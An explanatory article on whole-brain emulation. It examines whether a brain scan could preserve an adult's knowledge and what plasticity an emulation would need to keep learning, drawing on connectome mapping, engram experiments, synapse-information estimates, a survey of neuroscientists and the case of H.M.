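# Learning and training as limits on whole-brain emulation

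## What brain emulation is and where learning enters

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, propose scanning a brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on a powerful enough computer. Popular accounts usually call this mind uploading. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

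Much of the interest in brain emulation comes from the work an emulated person could do. A computer that runs a chemist's brain might do a chemist's work. But a chemist is useful because of some twenty-five years of growing up, schooling and practice, and it is unclear how much of that a computer model would inherit, or how quickly it could learn the rest.

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells, and a human brain has about 86 billion of them. One neuron influences another through a junction called a synapse, whose strength can change with experience. Plasticity is any brief or lasting change in synapses or neurons caused by activity, and neuroscientists think learning depends on it. Consolidation is the process by which a new, fragile memory becomes stable over hours to years. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and their connections.

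### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, distinguish "emulation" from "simulation", though people often use the terms interchangeably. Both match a brain's outputs, but an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of physical detail, which a simulation need not do.

Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model could copy the writer's style and opinions very well on subjects close to those in the diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the stored memory or report that there is none. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, because many different brains could have written the same pages.

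Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Write the state of a brain at time t as x(t), its inputs as I and its outputs as O. The brain then follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Here f is the rule that updates the brain's state from one moment to the next, and g is the rule that turns that state into behaviour. A second system simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its update rule is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. If the brain is chaotic, no model could strictly pass this test for long, because tiny differences at the start would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

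In this notation, the strengths of the synapses are part of the state x, and the way experience alters them is part of the rule f. A model can have every synapse right on the day of the scan and still have the wrong f. It would start with the person's knowledge but would not learn as the person would have.

These terms are still used inconsistently. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. But in *Building Brains on a Computer*, his essay for a general audience published by Asimov Press, he writes that they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. The definitions above follow the report.

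### From a living brain to a running model

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a sequence in which researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living animal, with electrodes or with fluorescent indicators under a microscope. They need these recordings to set the model's parameters and, later, to check whether the finished model behaves like the original.

Mapping comes next, and it destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a slow job called proofreading. The largest such project in a mammal so far covered one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A team at Baylor College of Medicine recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched films and YouTube clips, according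 to Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*. The Allen Institute then cut the tissue into roughly 28,000 layers, according to Princeton University (2025), and Princeton researchers traced the cells.

The third step turns the map into a running simulation by representing each neuron as a small set of equations. The simplest model neuron adds up incoming current, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and resets. More elaborate ones track the ion channels in the cell's membrane. A 2024 model of the fruit fly brain from a group at Berkeley used the simplest kind. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, the connectome supplied the wiring and the number of synapses between each pair of cells, which the modellers used as a stand-in for connection strength. Every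 neuron got the same threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Even so, the model traced the path from sugar-sensing cells to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, and some but not all of its predictions held up in living flies.

According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, a connectome alone does not show how strong the signal is at a contact between neurons or how the contact changes with learning. Modelers have to get both from other sources.

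Embodiment comes last, and means connecting the emulated brain to a real or simulated body that senses and acts in an environment. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems claimed to have done this for a fruit fly, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

None of these steps requires understanding how the brain as a whole produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly present this as a hypothesis. They suppose that a full inventory of the parts, plus the local rules by which the parts affect each other, would be enough, much as one can copy a program to a new machine without understanding the program. They also suppose that details below some scale don't matter. If the exact chemistry inside a synapse affects the rest of the brain only through the synapse's strength, the model can store the strength and leave out the chemistry. When they polled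 their workshop, most participants put the necessary detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two thought early emulations might have to go deeper, to the arrangement of protein complexes.

### How far the mapping has got

Complete connectomes exist only for very small animals. The first, from 1986, covered the 302 neurons of a nematode worm. The fruit fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons, followed in 2023, and the brain of an adult female fly in 2024, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* by MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that helped to make all three. The adult female's brain has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

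The fly maps have grown since the 2025 report. In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 160,000 neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the male equivalent in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB. The September paper is a smaller advance than its date suggests, because Zanichelli and colleagues had already listed the male map as fully proofread a year earlier, when it was a preprint. The mappers' next targets are small fish, the larval zebrafish and an adult *Danionella*, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

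The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but it is only 0.2% of a mouse's brain. Accounts differ on how much of its wiring diagram has been proofread. Princeton University wrote in April 2025 that people had proofread a major portion of the diagram, while five months later Zanichelli and colleagues described proofreading of a small fraction of the neurons as still under way. The later report seems more reliable because it compares the project with others and was not written to announce a discovery.

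The best human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. A surgeon removed it from a patient's temporal lobe to reach a lesion, and researchers cut it into 5,019 slices and spent a year imaging them, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it is 0.00007% of a human brain. Researchers had fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Mapping a whole mouse brain would take about 1,000 times as much data as this fragment did, according to Harvard Gazette (2024), and a human brain would take 2,000 to 2,800 times as much as the mouse brain, based on the report's storage estimates.

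Recording lags behind mapping. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, even in the worm.

Existing large models of mammal brains are simulations in the sense used above. A Japanese and American team ran a model of mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons on the Fugaku supercomputer, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. According to Asimov Press, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than a real one has. Stanford has announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain, which scientists would train on data they plan to collect over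 five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Training a model to match recorded data does not by itself make it an emulation, for the same reason that the diary model is not one.

Schons says any workable emulation must include plasticity, along with the wiring, accurate neural activity, some non-neuronal cells, and modulatory systems such as hormones. No existing model has all of them.

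### Three questions about learning

Discussions of emulation tend to conflate three questions: whether the emulation starts with the knowledge of the person it came from, whether it can learn anything new, and how long learning takes in real-world time.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap defines several levels of success. Level 4 is an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, but it need not resemble any particular person. Level 5 is an emulation of one individual that keeps most of that person's memories and skills. Level 6a is an emulation that can fill a social role, for instance by doing every task in an ordinary job. Level 6a is the one that matters for usefulness, but the roadmap mostly leaves it aside as too hard to define.

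The levels are listed in order, but a flawed emulation might not reach them in that order. Suppose engineers make an adult scan, meaning a scan of an educated adult's brain taken in the hope of preserving what the person knows, and the resulting emulation works except that its synapses never change. It might discuss tax law with a client on its first day but be unable to remember the client a week later. An untrained emulation would have the opposite problem. It has a human brain's general design and working plasticity but no learned knowledge, so it could eventually learn tax law, but only after somebody had raised it and taught it to read.

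Speed is a separate matter again. The roadmap counts an emulation as successful if it behaves like the original, "possibly with a speed difference". Subjective time is time as the emulated brain lives through it, and the speed-up factor k compares it with time outside:

k = subjective time ÷ outside time

At k = 1 an emulation runs at human speed. By the same formula, the real time needed for any amount of experience is the subjective time divided by k. Fifteen years of schooling would take eighteen months at k = 10. The Fudan model ran at 1/120 of biological speed, so its five minutes of modelled activity took about ten hours. At that rate the same schooling would take 1,800 years. This calculation assumes that everything the emulation learns from can keep pace with it.

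Sceptics start from the fact that a human brain is useful only after years of experience. A newborn has a brain but cannot do any job. Adults learned their skills slowly, through a body and from parents, teachers and co-workers, and they had to learn much of it in order, since nobody learns algebra before numbers. Sceptics argue that a computer cannot skip those years. Unless the scan captures what the experience left behind, somebody has to supply the experience again, and even an emulation that starts with an adult's knowledge must keep learning as its job changes. Faster hardware shortens only the part of learning that happens inside the computer. The economist Robin Hanson, who is not sceptical about emulation, grants part of this. He writes in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that in most jobs, most learning comes from watching and working with co-workers, and that at first most of those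 co-workers would be ordinary humans working at human speed.

Hanson makes the optimistic case. If the scan comes from an adult who already has a profession, nobody has to raise an emulated child. The emulation starts out knowing what the lawyer or programmer knew on the day of the scan, and on suitable hardware it can run faster than a person. In Hanson's worked example, it runs about 260 times as fast, so fifteen subjective years pass in three weeks. Its owner can also copy the trained brain like any other file, and each copy is "immediately ready" to work. In remarks printed by Gizmodo, Hanson said that a human being takes decades to build and has to learn individually, whereas one could train a single emulation to be a good lawyer and then make a billion good lawyers from it.

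## How much knowledge a brain scan could preserve

Hanson's billion lawyers all depend on one adult scan carrying a lawyer's knowledge into the computer. The argument that it would do so has three premises:

1. What an adult has learned lies in lasting physical structure in the brain, not in the electrical activity of the moment.
2. A scan can record that structure in enough detail.
3. A model built from the record can turn it back into working knowledge.

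If all three conditions hold, the emulation would not need schooling. The first has good evidence behind it, although neuroscientists disagree about which structures matter. That disagreement makes the second hard to judge, because nobody can say whether a scan is detailed enough without knowing what it has to capture. The third is the least certain of the three.

### Where long-term knowledge lies

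Surgeons sometimes cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation. The brain can fall electrically silent, but the patient's long-term memories survive. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, take this as evidence that old memories do not need continuous activity. They also cite experiments with drugs that stop cells from making new proteins. Such a drug disrupts a memory if the animal receives it during training or soon afterwards, but has no effect on recall if the animal receives it six or more days later. By then the memory seems to depend on something fairly stable.

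More direct evidence comes from work on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* describes a method, published in 2012, for switching on a particular memory in a mouse. The mice carry added genes that make highly active neurons produce a light-sensitive channel, but only while the drug doxycycline is absent. The experimenters withdraw the drug and give the mouse electric shocks in a box, so the neurons that are active during the shocks produce the channel. Later they put the mouse in a different box, where it has never been shocked, and shine blue light on those neurons. The mouse freezes, which is a sign of fear.

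A control in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* makes it unlikely that the light itself frightens the mouse. Experimenters shocked mice at 17 days old, an age from which mice normally forget such events. When they shone the light at 63 days, the mice froze. The light did not have this effect on other mice that had sat in the same box without shocks, though they had just as many light-sensitive neurons. The trace had apparently lasted more than six weeks in the shocked mice, even though they could no longer recall the event unaided.

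A memory's trace is also spread across brain regions. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reports that stimulating engram cells in a region of either the hippocampus or the amygdala set off activity elsewhere in the brain that resembled natural recall. A scan of the hippocampus alone would therefore miss much of what a person remembers.

These experiments measured memory only by whether a mouse froze. Knowledge of tax law is far richer, and nobody has activated that kind of memory with light. The experimenters could also find the right cells only because they had tagged them during learning. This second limit matters less for emulation. A scan of a lawyer's brain would contain no tags, but nobody would need to find the cells that hold tax law as long as the copy included them.

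It is less clear which feature of those cells holds the memory. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* describes an experiment in which Ryan and colleagues gave mice a drug that blocks protein synthesis straight after training. The drug prevented the strengthening of synapses that normally follows learning, and the mice later behaved as if they had forgotten the shocks. Shining light on the tagged cells still brought the fear back. So perhaps the memory was stored in which cells connect to which, and the strengthening only helped the mice recall it.

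*Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* disputes this account. A second dose of the drug just before the test, or a reminder such as a return to the training box, can also bring the memory back. On this view, the memory was accessible all along and never required new protein or stronger synapses. The dispute matters for scanning because an electron microscope can capture a memory stored in the pattern of connections, but probably not one stored in some chemical change inside the cells.

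Dendritic spines are the tiny bumps on a neuron's input branches where most excitatory synapses sit. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and reappear in the same places on rewarming, so something other than the spine must mark its location. Spines also come and go at normal temperature. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* gives turnover rates in rodents of up to 15% a day in sensory cortex and 5% a day in motor cortex. At 5% a day, if every spine were equally likely to vanish, half would be gone within two weeks. Animals remember things for much longer, so either lasting memories sit mostly in spines that persist, or the brain stores them redundantly. A scan that copied every spine would be enough in either case.

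The conclusion of *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) seems fair: the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but conclusive proof is still missing.

### How finely a scan would have to measure

If synapse strengths carry most of what a person knows, a scan has to measure them about as precisely as the brain sets them. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated that precision in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*.

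One study reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and containing 449 synapses. In a few places, one neuron's output fibre (its axon) made two synapses on the same input branch (dendrite) of another neuron. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals on both sides. If experience sets the size of a synapse, the two should be the same size, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is.

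Across 17 pairs of synapses from three animals, each pair connecting the same axon to the same dendrite, the two spines had nearly identical volumes. In the typical pair, the standard deviation was 8.3% of the mean. Synapses from one axon onto different dendrites, which have different histories, were no more alike than random pairs.

From smallest to largest, the spines in the block varied in volume by a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues worked out how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range if neighbouring sizes may overlap by 31%. Two bell curves overlap by that much when their centres are about two standard deviations apart, so a short version of the calculation is:

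number of sizes ≈ ln 60 ÷ (2 × 0.083) + 1 ≈ 26

information per synapse = log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

The count of 26 sizes is uncertain. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) analysed ten of the pairs from the same block with a different method. They found 24 sizes, with a standard error of about 5, and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. The number also varies with where the synapses are and their recent activity. In another layer of the hippocampus, *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* (Samavat, 2022) reports only 10 sizes, or about 3 bits, even after stimulation had raised the count.

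If the brain sets a synapse's size only to within about a tenth, measuring it more precisely in a scan adds little. Samavat and colleagues report that four people who traced the same spines disagreed by less than the natural variation within pairs of synapses. Electron microscopy is therefore already precise enough for synapses of this kind.

The total amount of data is also manageable. The human brain has more than 100 trillion connections, according to *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a collection of interviews from the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT. At 4.7 bits each, their strengths would fill about 59 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of hard drives. Recording which neurons are connected takes more space. According to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, choosing one target among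 N can store at most log₂ N bits. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to 36 bits per synapse, or roughly 450 terabytes in all. The true figure must be lower, since an axon can only connect to cells it passes. These figures describe what an ideal observer could read off the synapses, which is different from what the brain itself can store and retrieve, so 59 terabytes shouldn't be taken as a measure of what a person knows.

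Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy shows very little about which transmitter a synapse uses, which receptors it has or how ion channels are distributed, and that most existing connectomes lack this information. They describe an alternative, expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses and keeps molecular labels in place. It may become necessary, because synapse size is only one candidate for where memories are stored. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list several others: ion channels that make a neuron more or less excitable, chemical marks on its DNA and proteins, the insulation around axons, and the mesh of molecules between cells. Some of these may store the same information, in which case a scan could miss one without losing any of it.

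### What neuroscientists think

*What is memory?*, a 2016 paper by Poo and colleagues, stated that there was "a clear consensus" that the engram lies in specific assemblies of synapses. To check this, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed a survey between August and October 2024 to researchers who had published on engrams and to people listed in the programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They received 312 responses, 33 from the engram researchers and 279 from the conference group, and about three quarters of respondents finished the survey.

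Most of them (70.5%) agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synapse strengths rather than molecular details.

Fewer respondents agreed that a memory could be read out. The survey asked whether someone with enough scientific knowledge could in principle read at least one real memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain, complete down to its molecules. Only 45.6% agreed, and 32.1% disagreed. Nearly half thought a reader would also need measurements of changing neural activity. A majority thought a reader would need the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which is in some tension with the 70.5% figure. Ordinary electron microscopy doesn't supply that molecular information.

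Respondents also estimated the probability that an animal brain preserved under ideal conditions would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The preservation method was aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue with chemicals and then keeps it very cold. The median estimate was 41%, but few respondents gave a figure close to that. Their answers clustered around 75% and around 10%.

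For an emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour, respondents' median answer was 40% if the builders had a structural map of that animal's brain but activity recordings only from other animals of its species. The median rose to 62% if they also had detailed recordings from its own brain cells. Many respondents evidently thought that individual brains differ in ways a structural map doesn't show.

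These are opinions about something nobody has tried, from about one in fourteen of the people contacted. One respondent described an answer as "wild speculation". Expertise in memory made no significant difference to the decoding estimate. The engram researchers gave a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could be chance. The survey also treated all long-term memory as one category, although the brain may store the facts, skills and habits learned through schooling in different ways. Respondents were asked only what was theoretically possible, assuming perfect preservation, so the odds for an actual scan of a lawyer's brain must be lower.

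### From structure back to function

Modelling a brain requires the strength of each synapse, while a scan shows its size. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler, Köstinger and colleagues tested whether size predicts strength. Working with slices of mouse cortex, they inserted electrodes into two neighbouring neurons, made one fire and measured the response in the other. They also filled both cells with dye, then searched for every place where the two touched and examined each one under an electron microscope. The response increased linearly with synapse size. Team member Schuhknecht told the University of Zurich, in *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength*, that scientists could now estimate signal strength from a synapse's measured size.

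The experiment was difficult and the sample was small. In a doctoral thesis on what appears to be the same data, Schuhknecht reports that ten connected pairs of cells, with 16 synapses in total, met the quality standards. The correlation between total synapse area and response was 0.73. With only ten pairs, the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.2 to 0.9 for the true correlation. All the cells were of one type, in one layer of one cortical area. Synapse size was also not clearly related to the number of release sites, the places where a synapse can release a packet of transmitter. Holler and colleagues estimated an average of at least 2.7 release sites per synapse, whereas the textbook view was that a synapse releases one packet at a time.

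The thesis suggests that a cheaper brain scan using only light microscopy could mistake other contacts for synapses. Under the light microscope, the ten pairs of cells appeared to touch in 40 places. The electron microscope showed that 24 of these were not synapses between the two cells, and Schuhknecht could not tell in advance which ones.

So size can be used to estimate strength, at least for some synapses. But a wiring diagram that includes strengths may still not be enough to predict what a brain does. The usual counterexample is the nematode worm, whose full wiring diagram has been available for decades but whose brain activity nobody has managed to emulate. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, told the McGovern Institute that this shows a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings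 of the whole animal as it behaves.

Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, write that realistic network models remain underconstrained even when they include everything known about the connections. Many different values of the remaining parameters fit the same wiring but produce different activity.

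*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The modellers kept the fly's real wiring and at first chose the unknown properties of cells and synapses at random. This model correctly predicted whether different cell types respond more strongly to light or dark, but it did badly at predicting which direction of movement they respond to. The predictions became accurate after the modellers adjusted the unknown properties until the network could perform a visual task. Training on the task without the detailed wiring did not produce accurate predictions.

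Ila Fiete, a professor at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that early results based on connectomes show some promise. She thinks it would be difficult to do the same for a whole brain because nobody knows what most of its circuits do. The fly modellers could choose a sensible task because they knew the circuit handles vision. It is hard to imagine what task to choose for the part of a lawyer's cortex that stores knowledge of contract law.

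How much this limits the adult scan depends on whether the missing numbers vary from person to person. The electrical properties of a given type of neuron may be much the same in everyone. If so, researchers could measure them once, in tissue from other people, and reuse the measurements in every emulation. That would take years of laboratory work, but the emulations wouldn't need schooling. But if learning changes those properties cell by cell, as it would if excitability is part of how the brain stores memories, then they hold part of the lawyer's knowledge, which measurements from other brains can't supply.

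### Intact, degraded and empty copies

Real scans could fall anywhere on a scale, but three points on it are worth describing.

In the best case, the copy is intact and knows what the person knew on the day of the scan. A copied lawyer would have to catch up on new statutes and cases, learn the office's software, and get used to being an emulation. If the scan had been stored for ten years, the copy would have ten years of legal changes to study, much like a lawyer returning from a long absence, but it would not have to repeat its earlier schooling. This learning requires synapses that can change, which a scan alone does not guarantee.

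A degraded copy would keep some knowledge and lose or garble the rest, and what it had to relearn would depend on what went wrong. Small errors in measuring synapses would blur everything slightly. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* studies this in a deliberately simple model, using noise to represent badly measured spines and the loose relationship between spine size and synaptic strength. Even in that model, the paper describes recovering the stored patterns as neither trivial nor impossible. A cortical neuron communicates with around 10,000 others, according to the University of Zurich, so tracing software that attaches a branch of an axon to the wrong cell could misdirect a great many signals at once. A third kind of error is a wrong value for a general property, such as how easily a whole class of neurons fires. That could leave the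 emulation silent or in a permanent seizure even if its memories were intact, a problem that might be fixed by correcting the value but not by teaching.

The teachers of a degraded copy would first have to test it, since nobody would know in advance what was missing. An emulated lawyer who had forgotten a few statutes could look them up, but one who could no longer follow a long sentence would need something closer to rehabilitation.

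Recovery after brain injury is a poor guide to how much a degraded copy would recover, or how fast. People who lose their speech after a stroke often regain some of it with practice, and adults relearning words can draw on the rest of their education. But a stroke destroys one area and leaves others healthy, and the healthy areas can take over some of the work. Scanning errors would occur throughout the brain, including in the areas that would have to compensate. The patient's surviving synapses also still change as they did before the stroke, and an emulation's might not.

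In other respects the emulation is better off than the patient, because its engineers, unlike a neurologist, can go back to the stored scan, try different settings and keep the version that performs best.

Diffuse diseases probably resemble a degraded copy more closely than strokes do, and the mouse evidence on them is mildly encouraging. *Optogenetics*, a review of research on Alzheimer's disease, describes work by Roy, Arons and colleagues on memory loss in its early stages. Stimulating the engram cells with light brought back memories that had seemed lost, which suggests that the mice still had the memories but had trouble retrieving them. Strengthening the synapses onto those cells restored both the dendritic spines and the long-term memory. Some of what a degraded copy seemed to have forgotten might likewise still be there and need only a small repair. However, the experimenters knew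 which cells to stimulate, and someone repairing a copy might not.

The worst of the three outcomes is a working brain with no usable memories. It might see, move and react normally but know nothing the original had learned. This would happen if a scan captured the general design of the brain but missed whatever holds personal knowledge. Successes so far don't rule this out. As Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out, the fruit fly model that extends its proboscis for sugar reproduces an instinct, not anything an individual fly had learned. Such a copy would in practice be an untrained emulation, and its owners would have to teach it language, arithmetic and everything after them.

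### Filling the gaps from recordings

One proposal is to fit a model to records of the person, either to repair a poor copy or to do without the scan. These records could include letters, emails and videos, as well as data from wearable devices or brain implants used for some years before the scan. Engineers would adjust the model until it behaved as the person had.

Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, makes the boldest case for this. He proposes training a neural network to predict an animal's next brain activity and behaviour from what came before, without a wiring diagram or an account of mechanisms. His central conjecture is that behaviour depends on the patterns of activity in the brain, not on how those patterns arise. He cites experiments in which electrical stimulation from outside produced speech, images, emotions or the desire to act. With finer recordings and more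 data, he expects the predictions to improve until nobody could tell the model from the animal. He thinks enough data could be collected. Recording 128 channels in each of fifteen rodents, a thousand times a second for two years, would yield on the order of 100 trillion data points, about as many as he estimates were used to train GPT-4.

Mitelut calls these models emulators, but by Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions they are simulations. The label would hardly matter to an employer if the model could do the job. But like the model trained on a diary, it would lack anything that never came up during recording. A technique that a chemist last used twenty years ago may still be stored in her synapses but leave no trace in the data.

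Recording one person with Mitelut's 128 channels for two years would produce about 8 trillion numbers, or one for every twelve synapses in the brain. Samples taken a millisecond apart largely repeat each other, so the recording would contain even less useful information than that count suggests. A model could work with far fewer numbers than the brain has synapses, but its designers would then be relying on general human knowledge to fill in most of the person.

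Fitting a network to measured responses also has no unique answer. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* reports a computer search for small networks that would give a chosen set of responses. The search found around 4,500 that did so with varying accuracy. Networks that give the same measured responses may respond differently to inputs that weren't tested.

Fitting looks much more useful as a supplement to a scan. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, fixing the wiring leaves far fewer possibilities, and recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to choose between them. The survey's jump from 40% to 62% reflects a similar hope. Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious, writing that passively recorded activity often fails to determine a model's settings and that researchers need to stimulate neurons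 and observe the response. They add that data sets with both structure and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare. Collecting such data for a human would mean years of invasive recording in a healthy person who intended to be scanned later.

Fitting could help most with general settings, such as how excitable a class of cells is, because each setting affects millions of neurons and leaves traces throughout a recording. It is less suited to recovering particular memories. If engineers train a damaged copy on all of a lawyer's old letters until it gives the right answers, it may only have learned to sound like the lawyer, and they would have no letters left to test it with. It would be wiser to keep some letters out of the training and ask the copy about those.

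## What an emulated brain needs to form new memories

Suppose the repairs work and the emulated lawyer knows everything the original knew, but the engineers have left every synapse fixed at its scanned strength. On its first morning, the emulation could probably follow a client's question, since holding a sentence in mind for a few seconds seems to depend largely on ongoing neural activity. But once that activity changed, the emulation would have no memory of the question. By the afternoon it would have forgotten the client's name, the facts of the case and its own advice. It could never learn where the firm keeps its files or remember a new statute it had read.

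Written notes would help a little, but the emulation would have to reread the whole file after every interruption, and it would forget the first page before it reached the last. Language models also work with fixed connection weights, but the text of the conversation remains part of their input, and a brain has no equivalent. A fixed copy might still be useful for short, self-contained tasks, such as checking a single clause, if its owner restarted it from the scan each time, but an ordinary job requires much more than that.

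### The patient H.M.

The nearest human case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both of Molaison's temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events. He kept his intelligence, his speech and most of what he had learned when young. He could hold a number in mind while he rehearsed it, but lost it when distracted.

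The psychologist Brenda Milner and her colleagues reported in 1968 that he spent his weekdays at a rehabilitation centre, where his work included mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard for display. He could not describe the place, the work or his route there.

An emulation with fixed synapses would be worse off than Molaison in one way, because it could not improve with practice. Molaison had lost tissue, but the synapses in the rest of his brain could still change. When Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over three days, though each day he had no memory of having tried it before. An emulation would need this ability from the start, because its new body, real or simulated, would respond a little differently from the old one, and people adjust to such differences through practice. Molaison also lost some memories from the years before his operation,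 whereas a perfect copy would keep the memories from the years before it was made.

### Changes that last milliseconds to seconds

To restore the ability to learn, an emulation must model processes that run at very different speeds. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give a range from sub-millisecond processes to learning that takes days to years. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, all these processes belong to the update rule f, and most also add variables to the state x.

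When a neuron fires several times in quick succession, its later signals may weaken because the end of the axon runs short of transmitter, or strengthen because calcium left over from earlier spikes makes release more likely. In a common model of the weakening, each spike releases a fraction U of the available transmitter, and the stock then refills with a time constant τ. With U = 0.5 and τ = 800 milliseconds, the first spike releases half of a full stock. Fifty milliseconds later, the stock has recovered only to 0.53 of its full level, so a second spike releases about 0.27, roughly half as much as the first.

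These changes fade within seconds, so they can't store lasting memories. But a model without them would send the wrong signal whenever a neuron fired in a burst, and the longer-lasting changes depend on those signals. A scan shows how big the synapse is and, at good resolution, how many packets of transmitter lie close to the membrane, but it doesn't show U or τ. To measure those, researchers have to make a living neuron fire in bursts and record its partner's response. Zanichelli and colleagues write that even in the worm, researchers have only some of the electrical values they need for large parts of the nervous system.

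### Learning from the timing of spikes

Longer-lasting change often depends on the order in which two connected neurons fire. If the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, it may have helped to cause the second spike, and the synapse between them strengthens. If it fires just afterwards, the synapse weakens. Neuroscientists call this spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's, the usual formula for the change in strength, Δw, is:

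Δw = a₊ × exp(−Δt ÷ τ₊) when Δt is positive

Δw = −a₋ × exp(Δt ÷ τ₋) when Δt is negative

The two a values set the largest possible change, and the two τ values set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move apart. In the late 1990s Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured this in cultured rat neurons, and fits to their data give τ₊ of about 17 milliseconds and τ₋ of about 34. For illustration, let a₊ be 0.010 and a₋ be 0.005, and take a synapse with a strength of 1.00. If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one:

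Δw = 0.010 × exp(−10 ÷ 17) ≈ 0.00555

Sixty pairings, the number Bi and Poo used, raise a synapse's strength from 1 to 1.33 if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one. If the receiving neuron fires first, each pairing subtracts about 0.0037, and sixty lower the strength to 0.78. If the sending neuron fires 50 milliseconds ahead, sixty pairings add only 0.03. The emulation therefore has to reproduce spike timing to within a few milliseconds, or it will strengthen synapses that should weaken.

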